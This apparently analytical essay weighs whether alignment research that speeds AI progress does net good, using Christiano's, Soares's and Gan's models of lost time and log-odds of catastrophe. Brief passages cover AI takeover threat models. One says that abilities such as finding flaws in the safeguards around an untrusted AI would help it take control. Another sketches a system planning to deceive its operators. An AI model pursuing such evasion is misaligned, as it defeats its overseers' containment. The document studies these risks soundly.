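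But Christiano concedes that the head start helped less than he had hoped. He had expected more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other to help a human judge, to start giving interesting results on fairly small models, but he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. He thinks the most compelling argument against the work's impact is that safety researchers could have let others build RLHF and spent the time on approaches that worked at a smaller scale. Ngo goes further and says that, to a first approximation, the methods that RLHF was supposed to lead to never came. At c = 1, four lost weeks add about 0.08 percentage points of risk, so the work needed a d above 0.08 to be worthwhile. That is a small amount for a technique that the whole industry adopted, but a method that others would soon have supplied might fall short of it.

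### Whether an early push lasts

Speeding up AI progress by a week in 2018 may bring dangerous AI forward by more or less than a week. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* argues that taking small steps slightly earlier can have large consequences later, because progress compounds. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who has worked at DeepMind, objected that the "small increase" in the post's graph equaled a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. He wanted equations with actual numbers.

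If progress is exponential, compounding doesn't affect t. Suppose AI capabilities double every year and one discovery raises them by 5% overnight. The rest of the field would have taken

ln(1.05) ÷ ln(2) ≈ 0.07 years,

or about 26 days, to make the same gain. Every later milestone then arrives 26 days early, whether the discovery comes one year or ten years before dangerous AI. The difference in capabilities between the two worlds keeps growing, but the difference in dates stays the same.

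The answer changes if growth is faster than exponential, as one commenter pointed out. Suppose the growth rate rises in proportion to capabilities, which could happen if AI does more and more of AI research. A 5% jump in capabilities then cuts the remaining time by almost 5%, which is nearly six months if dangerous AI is ten years away but only five weeks if it is two years away. On this model, early research such as RLHF could have removed much more time than a method discovered today that raises capabilities by the same percentage.

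Christiano thinks early speedups in AI progress tend to shrink over time. He finds it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced in 2023 would bring dangerous AI forward by only half a year, because building chips, training people and developing products also take time. He also thinks that holding back RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI, then invest more abruptly once they realised their mistake. In his view, this later catch-up cancels most of the benefit of going slowly.

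Ngo distrusts this reasoning because people can apply it to whatever they want to speed up. Someone who favours faster algorithms assumes that investment will be the limit later, while someone who favours more investment assumes that something else will be. If safety-minded people find reasons to accelerate every input, nothing remains to slow progress down. Chip supply is the best remaining candidate, but Ngo observes that many of the same people now take seriously the possibility that AI will improve itself rapidly through software alone. Christiano's discount of one half may have been fair for 2023, but it is harder to justify for research published now, because a slowdown that comes after dangerous AI has arrived can't recover any of the lost time.

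### The companies that safety researchers helped build

A separate objection is that all these estimates count only the by-products of technical work, while people worried about AI also helped to found and lead the companies that build it. In a 2026 exchange about how safety researchers affect timelines, one participant argued that OpenAI and Anthropic alone account for a huge share of the past decade's progress, and that both are closely tied to the safety community. On this view, any estimate that leaves out the creation of those companies is far too low.

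Ngo's history supports much of the factual claim. Shane Legg gave talks warning about the danger of advanced AI before he co-founded DeepMind. Dario Amodei ran OpenAI's safety team and led the effort to scale up GPT-3, which he justified partly by arguing that better safety research needed more capable models. He then left and co-founded Anthropic. DeepMind paid relatively little attention to OpenAI's early language models until Irving arrived and helped shift its focus towards them. Safety arguments helped motivate or justify several of these developments, none of which was an accidental side effect of an experiment.

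Another participant in the 2026 exchange replied that those years were unusual because few researchers took general AI seriously, so safety people made up a large share of those who did. Now that the whole industry is pursuing general AI, one more person taking up safety work should accelerate it much less. The first participant disagreed, arguing that many researchers now talk about general AI because it has become respectable, but the people who think independently about where the technology is going still set its direction. In this participant's view, Anthropic caught up from far behind partly because its staff took self-improving AI more seriously than their rivals did.

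A broad count of harms needs an equally broad count of benefits. If t includes the founding of Anthropic, d has to include whatever its safety research and influence on other companies have achieved.

How much of this history belongs in t depends on the decision. It matters a great deal when judging whether the safety movement has done more good than harm since 2015. Someone deciding whether to fund an interpretability project today can't undo the founding of OpenAI, and should ask how likely the project is to lead to something similar. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the people it trains will start a company that removes another three months. That adds about 22 hours to t, which is negligible for a project that removes half a percentage point of risk. But for one newcomer's career, it exceeds the break-even point of 14 hours at c = 1. The founding argument is therefore most worrying for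 programmes that recruit and train many people who each make a small contribution to safety.

### Making AI better at alignment research

By 2026 the dispute had spread to work that deliberately improves AI's abilities. If AI systems are to do much of the alignment research, they will need to be good at philosophy and other subjects where answers are hard to check. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, among others, have suggested speeding up progress on these abilities in particular. They think it is safer to hand alignment research to less capable models, which requires those models to become good at it early.

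One critic of such plans replied that the same weaknesses hold back AI research in general. A model that reasons better about messy conceptual problems may also become better at choosing experiments or designing new kinds of model. The critic's main precedent is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user tells a model to work through a problem step by step. This improved performance on many kinds of task and helped lead to today's reasoning models, though it had looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers. Similarly, Ngo can easily imagine that a programme to automate alignment research would have invented reasoning models itself if it had begun a few years earlier.

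Nobody has a good estimate of how much time chain-of-thought prompting removed. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* claims that a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text-based game, knew the technique for a few years before it spread, and that this delay slowed progress drastically. A commenter on the post argues that the delay had almost no effect, because the technique became popular at about the time models became good enough to use it. If that is right, an important idea can still have a tiny t, because publishing it earlier would have changed almost nothing.

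The critic also accused supporters of contradicting themselves. Supporters say that improving conceptual reasoning is tractable because companies neglect it, but also that their work won't accelerate AI because companies have already found all the easy improvements. These claims can't both be true if conceptual reasoning overlaps heavily with the skills that AI research needs.

A researcher who works on making models better at philosophy answered that the overlap is small. A speaker of Ainu, a language with very few living speakers, could make models much better at debating ethics in Ainu without making them any better at it in English. Capabilities researchers had often told him that his philosophical training data was too remote from their models' tasks to help much. He agreed that new training techniques tend to spread from one field to another, so he preferred to produce data and tests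 for philosophy. The critic's precedent was a technique, which makes it weaker evidence about data and tests. It is still relevant, because a test that helps a company improve philosophical reasoning may also help it improve other reasoning that is hard to check.

Christiano's more general argument is about opportunity cost. Companies already work so hard on coding, AI research and other general abilities that outsiders can add very little. Suppose ten safety researchers join 10,000 people working on those abilities. By his rule of thumb, progress speeds up by about 0.03%, which removes about five hours from a two-year timeline. The ten researchers do little harm, but they also waste their time, and that is the stronger reason for them to work on something else. If they instead join 20 people working on AI's philosophical reasoning, they increase the effort by half. A project that seems safe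 because others would do the same work anyway may therefore also have little benefit.

By the same reasoning, alignment research could do harm that t does not measure. Some abilities, such as finding flaws in the safeguards that developers put around an AI they don't trust, would help an AI take control but are far from anything companies are trying to train. Because nobody else is working to improve these abilities, a few safety researchers could advance them a long way. Dangerous AI might not arrive any sooner, but it would be harder to contain, which would make d smaller or even negative.

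## What a lost year costs in safety

The risk added by each lost year, c, depends on what researchers, companies and governments would have done with that year and how much their work would have lowered the risk.

Comparing futures in which AI arrives early with futures in which it arrives late overstates c. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) considers AI research becoming fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045, and finds that the risk of an AI takeover is probably lower on the later dates. One reason is that the world would have more safety researchers and knowledge by then, and a project that hastens AI does take some of that away. Another is that a late arrival would suggest that AI is hard to improve, so the final stages would probably go more slowly too. But a project that brings AI forward by a month doesn't change how hard AI is to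 improve, so the full difference in risk between 2027 and 2035 is larger than the reduction that eight extra years would bring by themselves.

### Research that nobody can hurry

Soares uses a simplified model to explain why losing time could be so harmful. Suppose that aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Different people can work on 900 of these at once, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 require serial time. They form four chains of 25 years each, and each step in a chain depends on the one before, so a chain takes 25 calendar years however many people are hired.

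If dangerous AI is 26 years away, researchers can finish with a year to spare. If a project completes all 900 years of the parallel work but brings AI forward by two years, they have only 24 years, a loss Soares calls a "death sentence". The chains are unfinished when AI arrives, so the completed parallel work does not help.

The model has such a sharp cliff because it assumes the arrival date is known. Suppose instead that the date follows a normal distribution with a mean of 26 years and a standard deviation of five. The chance of having at least 25 years is then about 58%. Losing two years moves the mean to 24 and cuts the chance to about 42%. If survival depends entirely on finishing the chains, c is about 8 percentage points per year.

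| Mean time until dangerous AI | Chance of having 25 years | Chance after losing two years | Cost of losing half a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 years | 79% | 66% | 3.0 points |
| 26 years | 58% | 42% | 3.9 points |
| 17 years | 5.5% | 2.3% | 1.0 point |
| 10 years | 0.135% | 0.034% | 0.04 points |

The example project gains 0.5 points and loses half a year. It does harm if the mean is 29, 26 or 17 years, but is clearly worthwhile if the mean is ten. Someone who expects AI in about ten years has almost no hope of finishing the chains, and so loses almost nothing if AI comes sooner. Pessimism based on short timelines can therefore make lost time matter less, but only if the pessimism is extreme. A mean of 17 years gives a catastrophe estimate of about 95%, the same as the pessimist's, and losing half a year still takes away twice what the project gains.

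The forecast also has to be fairly certain for the project to be worthwhile. With a mean of ten years and a standard deviation of ten instead of five, the chance of having 25 years rises to nearly 7%. Losing half a year then subtracts about 0.6 points, slightly more than the project adds. This figure is rough because a bell curve this wide puts some probability on dates that have already passed. Most of c now comes from the small chance that AI takes much longer than expected, so a single expected date isn't enough to calculate it.

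A pessimist who uses this model to excuse lost time faces a further difficulty. If survival requires 25 years of serial work and AI is ten years away, it's hard to see how any project could lower the risk by half a percentage point. The gain would have to come some other way, perhaps because cruder methods turn out to be good enough or governments halt AI development. But a lost year might also reduce the chance of success that way, and then c would be higher than the table suggests.

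Soares is much more favourable to theoretical work on the nature of minds and optimisation, even if it might hasten AI, because he thinks it advances the serial part. In his model, a project that shortens the necessary serial work by a year and brings AI forward by half a year is worth doing. That condition is hard to meet with his toy numbers, though, because all four chains take 25 years and shortening only one doesn't bring the finish any closer.

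### Is alignment research really serial?

Soares's case for serial time rests mainly on the history of mathematics and physics. He doubts that anyone could have reached general relativity without years of concentrated thought. He also thinks fields often build on subtly bad concepts until a new generation, trained in the old framework but not attached to it, finds a better one. If alignment needs three such rounds, a crowd of researchers in the final five years won't be enough. By contrast, he thinks many people could study in parallel how existing AI systems behave.

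Christiano rejects Soares's claim that alignment progress is serial while capabilities progress is parallel, and says in the discussion of *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* that Soares gives no real evidence or argument for it. That seems too harsh, since Soares's historical examples are an argument, though a selective one. A commenter on his post pointed out that they all come from theoretical work, which is unusually serial. Engineering can go much faster with more people, as it does in wartime. Another commenter replied that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. Once somebody has a framework, many engineers could help implement it.

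How far the serial model applies thus depends on whether alignment needs a new theory. One participant in a later debate guessed that an enormous amount of ordinary machine-learning research, done very well and at the right time, could cut the risk of takeover from 50% to 5%. If so, the number of researchers and the quality of their work matter more than the number of calendar years.

The same guess came with the claim that much of this work is far easier with powerful AI systems to experiment on. This is a separate objection to Soares, because if researchers can't do the most useful work until such systems exist, a year of waiting for them is worth little. In interpretability, for example, the internal features of a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits make little sense to people, while those of a much larger network trained on photographs mostly do. Researchers had to wait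 for the larger networks before they could learn much from studying such features.

Soares anticipated the objection in an imaginary conversation with a conscientious capabilities researcher. The researcher expects the best minds to turn to alignment once a misaligned system is in front of them, and so expects the last few calendar years to contain a huge number of researcher-years. Soares replies that this helps only if little of the work is serial. He also expects those last years to be few, because several teams will probably make the key discoveries at about the same time, companies will protect their secrets badly, and excited people will persuade themselves that it is safe to continue.

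The 25 years in the model, however, are for human researchers. AI systems that could do original theoretical work might finish a chain in far fewer calendar years. One commenter imagined each generation of AI being aligned well enough to help align the next, so that alignment methods always stay ahead of the systems. The total number of years would then matter less than how long people have capable, trustworthy AI before dangerous AI arrives.

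Some serial preparation happens outside research. Another commenter suggested that enhanced humans, intelligent enough to make alignment easier, could be adults in about 30 years. AI could speed up the science, but the children would still need the same time to grow up. Governments may also need years to build the trust that treaties require. So someone who rejects Soares's view of research can still think that some useful preparation can't be hurried.

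### Early years and late years

In the serial model, a lost year does the same damage whether it comes early or late. Christiano thinks the years just before dangerous AI arrives are much more valuable than earlier ones, because by then governments and companies will take the danger more seriously and researchers will have better systems to study. He guesses that most of the safety community's work is worth less than a tenth as much as work done closer to catastrophe.

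He combines this with his view that a year's advance now would bring dangerous AI forward by only half a year. The world would then lose a year of the early period and gain half a year in the late period. If late years are twice as valuable as early ones, the gain offsets the loss.

To put this in percentage points, let an early year of preparation remove a points of risk and a late year remove b, and let r be the share of the lost year that comes back later. The cost of losing one early year is then

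a − r × b.

With a = 0.6, b = 1.2 and r = 0.5, losing the early year leaves the risk unchanged. If only a quarter of a year comes back, the risk rises by 0.3 points. If half a year comes back and late years are worth 1.8 points, the risk falls by 0.3 points. The basic formula misses these differences if it uses one average value for all years. It would then count only the half year by which AI arrives sooner, and at c = 1 it would give a 0.5-point increase even in the first case, where the risk doesn't change.

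Christiano thinks that hastening AI was probably beneficial until around the time of GPT-3, and that the world would have been better off if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010. By early 2023 he considered faster progress probably harmful, though less so than a simple count of lost months implies. He said he might change his mind if it turned out that really good safety work couldn't begin until there were systems with risks to study. He also said that faster progress could be significantly harmful if catastrophically risky AI was very close.

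The reply from *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* agrees that faster progress had become harmful, but puts the turning point at about GPT-2. The main disagreement is over whether the field would have made up for a delay. Christiano assumes that it was heading for large, general language models anyway, so a delay would mostly have led to faster catch-up. The reply argues that this direction was partly an accident, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 drew everyone's attention to making models larger. Without them, researchers might have pursued symbolic methods or divided problems among small networks, and the reply argues that either would have been safer. If so, an extra year at that stage could have been very valuable, because the field might have taken a different approach. This is hard to test, and it is a stronger argument about 2019 than about today, when the industry has been committed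 to its current approach for years.

Weak evidence also suggests that most of the lost time is never recovered. A contributor from the research group AI Impacts described unpublished work on the history of AI and other technologies. If a steady underlying trend drives progress, a sudden advance should be followed by slower progress as the trend catches up. In the data, however, a large advance seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress. The dataset was small, the statistics weren't rigorous, and the work didn't cover technologies approaching their limits.

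Another comment on the post described the ideal case for Christiano's argument. Suppose AI is certain to arrive in ten years, and pressing a button makes five years of progress happen at once, followed by five years with no progress. AI still arrives on the same date, but people have five extra years with the more advanced systems. In practice, a discovery also attracts investment and gives researchers new ideas, which make a five-year standstill less likely.

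The importance of late years can also make losing a year more harmful. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and many of the people for AI safety, at 10–25% a year. If safety work grew at that rate for ten years, the last year would contain 15–22% of the decade's work, and bringing AI forward by a year would remove that year. Christiano's argument avoids this problem only to the extent that preparation depends on AI progress rather than the passage of time. Earlier systems would bring earlier government action if alarming systems cause governments to act, but they wouldn't help if new researchers need ten years of training.

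The commenter who asked Soares to "get quantitative" offered numbers for the period he thought mattered most, from the first understanding of general machine intelligence to strong superintelligence. He guessed that each doubling of this period improves the value of the future by 0.5–1%. If we treat that as percentage points of survival, losing half a year lowers the chance of survival by 0.5–1 points in a one-year period, 0.2–0.4 points in a two-year period, and less than 0.1 points in an eight-year period. On these numbers, the example project does harm only if the period is very short. A second commenter thought the whole approach was mistaken, because he expected people to build superintelligence before they understood what it was made of.

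The AI Futures Project also values time more when it comes late in AI development. *How to pace the US frontier*, its set of proposals from August 2026, criticises a fixed limit on the computing power that companies may use for AI research, because most of the time gained would come while systems are still relatively weak. The project would prefer to slow down later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and AI systems are clever enough to help with alignment and government. If its latest forecasts are right, research published now shortens this more valuable period, and very little time remains to recover any of the loss.

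### What a month does to the risk

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a model with more basic assumptions to calculate how much a month of delay changes the risk. He needs this result to explain why competing companies develop AI faster than they would under a common rule, which is the paper's main subject.

The model treats danger as a hazard, which is the rate at which catastrophe occurs per month, given that it hasn't occurred yet. Adding up the hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a catastrophe probability of about 11%. A probability of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.

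Gan divides the danger into two parts. State hazard comes from having a system of a given ability in use, and it accumulates for as long as the system is there. Step hazard comes from training a more capable system whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far AI advances, not on how long the advance takes. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both:

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

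Slower development lowers risk by giving safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also raises risk by adding months of exposure to each system. Gan defines the "value of a month" as the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers cumulative hazard.

His scenario begins when AI fully automates coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed, the scenario lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, split equally between state hazard and step hazard. Three quarters of the danger falls in roughly the last three months. An ordinary month of safety research lowers every later hazard by 8.3%.

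In this scenario, one more month of delay lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.108 through extra safety knowledge and raises it by about 0.026 through extra exposure, for a net reduction of 0.083. (The resemblance to the 8.3% is a coincidence.) Losing a month raises cumulative hazard from 1.386 to about 1.469 and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 77%.

Two points a month is very large by the standards of the earlier examples. A project that removed half a percentage point of risk would break even if it shortened the 18 months by about one week. When companies in the model put nearly all their computing power into making AI more capable, the period shrinks by 3.4 months and the risk rises to 81%. The example project would shorten the period by even more than that to remove half a point of risk.

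These figures apply to time lost from the final 18 months. If a technique makes that period start a month sooner without shortening it, the world loses a month of earlier preparation instead, which Gan's calculation doesn't cover. Christiano's and Habryka's estimates for ChatGPT concern the arrival date of general AI, so multiplying them by two points a month would be a mistake unless all the lost time came from those final 18 months.

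How much risk a lost month adds also depends on how dangerous the period is. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk, Gan finds that a month is worth 0.017 of cumulative hazard instead of 0.083, so losing one raises the risk from 25% to about 26.3%. At risks of 10% and 5%, the increases are about 0.6 and 0.3 percentage points. A lost month adds less risk in these cases because there is less danger for safety research to remove. For the same reason, making safety research more productive doesn't always make a month more valuable. An extra month gives no protection if research is useless, and little if research is so productive that little danger remains.

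### Where the numbers come from

The main inputs are illustrative, not measured. The 18 months, the 75% and the number that determines the productivity of safety research all come from a scenario that the AI Futures Project gave "for the sake of example", while saying it was highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. In that scenario, outside assessors estimate each company's risk, the government limits that risk, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 40%.

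Gan uses this to estimate the value of extra time, assuming that a 12-month pause at the start of the period would achieve the same reduction. This assumption overstates the effect of a pause, because the proposed system would also encourage companies to withdraw a misaligned model, use safer designs that cost more, and monitor their systems better. Some of the 35-point reduction should therefore be attributed to those measures rather than to the extra time.

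The effect of this choice is easy to calculate with the version of the model in Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. It considers a pause after which the company resumes development exactly where it left off. The value of a month of pause is

knowledge gained × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still.

At the start of the scenario, this is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024, or about 0.117. Suppose the 12-month pause alone would have reduced the risk only to 60%, and other measures accounted for the rest of the reduction. A month of research would then add about 0.037 of safety knowledge instead of 0.086. The first month would be worth about 0.048, less than half as much, even though the danger at full speed is the same.

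Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of takeover at about 7% under a plan with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and at about 75% with almost no safety effort. Spread evenly over the ten years, the difference is nearly 7 points a year. This is only a rough estimate of c, because the plans also differ in political will and effort. It suggests that Gan's figure of about two points for a single month is high as an average, though it could be right for a few critical months.

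Gan's second paper also helps with the dispute over early and late years. In its basic scenario, a pause helps most at the very beginning, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows. For Christiano's view to hold, safety research has to become more productive as AI improves, and some of what people learn from weak systems has to become useless for stronger ones. Gan tests research productivity that triples over the period and knowledge that loses half its value. With the rise in productivity alone, the best time for a 12-month pause is still the very start. With the loss of knowledge alone, it is about two months in, but waiting until then gains almost nothing. With both, it is just after the ninth month, though waiting until then lowers the risk by only three points more than pausing at once.

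### When a lost month makes the world safer

The value of a month can be negative. Suppose that all the danger comes from having AI systems in use, at a steady 1% a month before allowing for safety knowledge, and that the danger ends when AI reaches the top level. Safety research makes each month less dangerous than the last. But waiting another month adds one more dangerous month at the end, and what people learn in that month can't make the earlier ones safer, so c is negative.

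Extra time is valuable in Gan's main scenario because the later systems are much more dangerous than the earlier ones, and delay lets people face them with more safety knowledge. If safety research produces no knowledge, this benefit disappears. Gan considers a rule that limits capability research to 7.7% of a company's computing power and stretches the 18 months to 30. When safety research produces nothing, the rule raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points because people spend longer with dangerous systems.

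A month can also have a negative value near the end of the period, even if research works, because the systems in use are already very dangerous by then and little future danger remains for new knowledge to reduce. How soon the value turns negative depends on how the company uses its computing power during the pause.

| Use of computing power during a pause | Speed of safety learning | Value of the first month, if the pause starts at once | Pausing becomes harmful after |
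|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research keeps its usual share | normal | 0.117 | month 15.9 |
| Capability research's share goes to safety | 2.16 times normal | 0.255 | month 16.7 |
| Everything goes to serving customers | half normal | 0.057 | month 14.8 |

In the basic scenario, then, extra time improves safety for most of the 18 months and reduces it only in the last two or three. This result depends on the danger ending with the period, for instance because the most capable AI is still under control and helps to align its successors. If the danger continues, knowledge gained at the last moment protects people for much longer, so delay can be worthwhile even in the last months.

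Because computing power keeps growing, a company that pauses for a year at the start resumes with more chips and can move through the later, more dangerous stages faster. In Gan's scenario this lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything during the pause. But he assumes that the danger of each step depends only on its size. If rapid progress is dangerous in itself, as people who worry about a compute overhang believe, moving faster through those stages could raise the risk.

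A longer wait for advanced AI also leaves more time for other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics and wars between great powers. This lowers c if advanced AI would help to end those dangers. Two contributors to Forethought's note estimated the chance of avoiding such catastrophes over roughly the next century. One put it at 97% if AI research is fully automated by 2027, 96% if by 2035 and 95% if by 2045. The other gave 98.5%, 97% and 95.5% for the same dates. By these estimates, each year of waiting lowers the chance by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, although both contributors describe their numbers as guesses and include disasters that humanity would survive. The estimates apply only to futures without an AI takeover, so the moderate should subtract roughly 0.08–0.15 from c and the pessimist no more than 0.01. For a moderate who starts with c at 0.2, that could remove most of it.

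## Does near-certain catastrophe change the verdict if only survival counts?

The basic formula, d − c·t, does not contain p, and so far the pessimist and the moderate have mostly used the same d and c. But people's reasons for disagreeing about p can also affect how much they think a project achieves (d) or how much harm they think a lost year does (c), so a high p can matter indirectly.

### Why the same research may remove less risk

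Two people can agree about the quality of a piece of research but disagree about p, and log-odds are a way to describe that quality. The odds of catastrophe are p/(1 − p), or 19 for the pessimist and 0.25 for the moderate. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, about 2.94 for the pessimist, −1.39 for the moderate and 0 for somebody at 50%. A step of a given size in log-odds changes the probability less near 0% or 100% than near 50%.

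In the log-odds model, a given piece of research lowers log-odds by a fixed amount, k, whatever the starting risk. If k is 0.10, the research multiplies the odds by e^(−0.10), or about 0.905. The pessimist's odds fall from 19 to 17.2 and the moderate's from 0.25 to 0.226.

| Starting risk, p | Risk after the research | Points removed, d |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.4% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 47.5% | 2.5 |
| 95% | 94.5% | 0.5 |
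| 99% | 98.9% | 0.1 |

These reductions follow from the slope of the curve that turns log-odds back into probability. If L is the log-odds, then p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)), and the slope of p with respect to L is p(1 − p). For small k, therefore,

d ≈ p(1 − p) × k.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at even odds, 0.16 at 20%, 0.0475 at 95% and 0.0099 at 99%. It is just as small for optimists. One writer on AI risk puts p at 2.6%, and at that estimate the same research would lower p by about 0.24 percentage points, half as much as for a pessimist at 95%.

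On this model, our two judges disagree about the research without noticing. Both put d at 0.5, but that requires a k of 0.10 for the pessimist and only about 0.03 for the moderate. If they agreed that k was 0.10, the moderate's d would be 1.6, and he would have three times as much reason as the pessimist to support the project.

In April 2022, Yudkowsky proposed measuring progress in log-odds, in an essay he half disguised as an April Fools' joke. He thought survival so unlikely that doubling the chance would take it "from 0% to 0%", but he still counted a doubling of the odds as one bit of progress, or 0.69 in natural-log units. He also wrote that he had worked hardest when survival seemed closer to 50%, where a given gain in log-odds adds most to the probability of survival, and that he was now trying a little less hard.

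Christiano rejected most of the essay's factual claims but liked the measure. He imagined a spectacular advance on an important alignment problem. He might then lower his estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, while Yudkowsky might go from 99% to 98%. The first drop is ten percentage points and the second is one, but by the essay's measure each is roughly one bit. Christiano thought that people could often agree about how much a project helps to solve the problem, and that their real disagreement was over how likely humanity is to fail anyway.

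Thomas Kwa, another participant, gave a reason why research might work like this. Suppose humanity survives only if the quality of its alignment research exceeds some threshold T. Nobody knows how good the research will turn out to be, so its quality has an average m and a spread s. If the uncertainty follows a logistic curve, which looks much like a bell curve with fatter tails, then

log-odds of survival = (m − T)/s.

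A project that raises m by one unit adds 1/s no matter where T lies, so the pessimist, who believes that T is far above m, and the moderate, who believes that it is below, give the project the same credit. The result doesn't depend much on the exact curve. A small improvement gives the pessimist 30% as many points as it gives the moderate with a logistic curve, and 37% as many with an ordinary bell curve.

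Log-odds can measure what research achieves without measuring what survival is worth. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) looks for a scale on which people should be willing to spend the same amount on every step, but admits that it has no good case for using log-odds that way. If only survival counts, there is no good case, because going from a 5% to a 6% chance of survival is exactly as valuable as going from 80% to 81%, even though the first is a much bigger step in log-odds.

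A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay showed that maximising average log-odds can lower the probability of survival. A coin flip between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival gives a 0.55% chance overall, which is better than a guaranteed 0.5% chance. But the coin flip's average log-odds correspond to only about 0.3%, so someone maximising log-odds would choose the guaranteed 0.5%. Yudkowsky replied that people should aim for probability in the long run and treat log-odds as a short-term target while survival remains unlikely.

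### When research cuts risk by a fixed percentage

In some estimates, research instead removes a fixed fraction of the risk. One commenter in a discussion about the value of AI safety careers suggested that each doubling of all the safety work done so far removes a set percentage of the risk, and mentioned 5–10% as a possible figure. At 5%, a doubling lowers the pessimist's risk estimate from 95% to 90.25% and the moderate's from 20% to 19%, so the pessimist now sees a gain of 4.75 points and the moderate only 1. Removing half a point would take about 7% more cumulative work by the pessimist's estimate and about 41% more by the moderate's.

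Christiano reasons similarly in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He multiplies the share of the future he expects humanity to lose through failed alignment, about 10%, by the elasticity of that loss, meaning the percentage by which it falls when effort rises by 1%. The method is sound, but the elasticity can vary with p. In the log-odds model, research removes a fraction (1 − p) × k of the risk, and this fraction is 16 times smaller when p is 95% than when p is 20%.

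The better model depends on why p is high. If catastrophe happens only when several independent safeguards all fail, making one of them 10% less likely to fail cuts the total risk by 10%. For a pessimist with p at 95%, that adds 9.5 percentage points to the chance of survival. But if survival requires five independent things to go right, each with a 55% chance, the chance of survival is about 5%. Making one of the five 10% more likely, at 60.5%, raises survival to about 5.5%, a gain of only half a point.

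The log-odds model resembles the safeguards case when p is low and the five-step case when p is high. Yudkowsky's account of the danger is much closer to the five-step case. He imagines that interpretability researchers notice signs that a system is planning to deceive its operators. For this to help, their managers would have to shut the project down on uncertain evidence, and every rival company would have to hold back too. Better interpretability improves only one of these steps. A pessimist who shares this view shouldn't expect a doubling of research to remove nearly five points.

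A fixed percentage makes more sense for somebody who thinks p is high because hardly anyone has tried to lower it. The commenter who suggested the rule argued that if catastrophe is likely without any effort, there is more risk for effort to remove. Another forum user found the small size of the field reassuring. On his figures, the world invests over $600 billion a year in AI and spends less than $0.2 billion on safety, so doubling safety work is far easier than noticeably changing the pace of capabilities. If every extra safety dollar sped up AI as much as an ordinary AI dollar, the doubling would bring a ten-year timeline forward by about a day. This argument works well for the average safety dollar, but less well for an unusual technique such as RLHF.

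The verdict also depends on how many projects are being considered. In the log-odds model, the pessimist's first project removes only half a percentage point of risk, but each project makes the next one more valuable because risk falls faster as it approaches 50%. Thirty projects with a k of 0.10 would cut his risk from 95% to about 49%, or roughly 1.5 points per project. They would cut the moderate's risk from 20% to about 1%, or roughly 0.6 points per project. The pessimist can therefore think that one more project achieves very little, yet value a huge research programme more than the moderate does.

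### Lost time may shrink by the same factor

A pessimist might now argue that alignment research isn't worth its cost in time, because it removes so little risk at 95%. The argument fails if lost time also acts on log-odds. Suppose that each lost year raises log-odds by g, because researchers and governments do less preparation. The project then changes log-odds by −k + g·t, and the net gain in survival is approximately

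p(1 − p) × (k − g·t).

The factor p(1 − p) multiplies both the gain and the loss, so it affects the size of the result but never its sign. With k = 0.10 and half a year lost, the project breaks even at g = 0.20 for every value of p.

| Starting risk, p | Net gain if g = 0.1 | Net gain if g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.79 points | −0.81 points |
| 50% | +1.25 points | −1.25 points |
| 95% | +0.24 points | −0.23 points |
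| 99% | +0.05 points | −0.05 points |

The cancellation also occurs outside the log-odds model. If the project and the lost time each change the risk by a fixed percentage, p multiplies both effects and so doesn't change the sign of the result. The verdict can depend on p only if the effects of research and lost time vary with p in different ways. So a pessimist who reduces d because he thinks research is nearly hopeless has to ask whether the rest of the world's preparation is nearly hopeless too. In the serial-time model, for example, a lost year also did very little harm when success was extremely unlikely.

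Suppose instead that the pessimist reduces d but keeps c fixed in percentage points. With c = 1 and k = 0.10, he loses 0.5 points from the lost half-year and gains 0.5 from the project, so he is indifferent. The moderate also loses 0.5 but gains 1.6, and strongly approves. They now disagree only because the pessimist assumes that a lost year does about three times as much damage in log-odds as the moderate thinks, which may be right but needs to be justified.

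A single value of p can also describe very different situations, and a pessimist's verdict depends less on p than on how he imagines humanity might survive. Somebody might be 90% sure that humanity is doomed whatever anyone does, and give even odds of survival otherwise, for a total risk of 95%. Research with a k of 0.10 then matters only in the hopeful 10% of cases, where it lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points, or 0.25 points overall. The harm from losing a year also depends entirely on those cases. It may be small if they are hopeful because alignment turns out to be easy, but large if they are hopeful because people have decades to work on it.

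Yudkowsky warns against taking this reasoning too far. Someone who plans only for the hopeful cases can keep adding convenient assumptions until the world they are planning for has almost no chance of being real. He adds that unexpected developments make a hard problem harder at least as often as they make it easier. The warning applies both to researchers who assume their own technique will work and to those who assume a few more months will prevent catastrophe.

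### If extra time might stop AI altogether

The most important exception to the cancellation is that governments might halt the development of dangerous AI. A halt replaces the existing risk with a different one instead of shifting the log-odds by a small fixed amount, and a pessimist gains far more from this than an optimist does.

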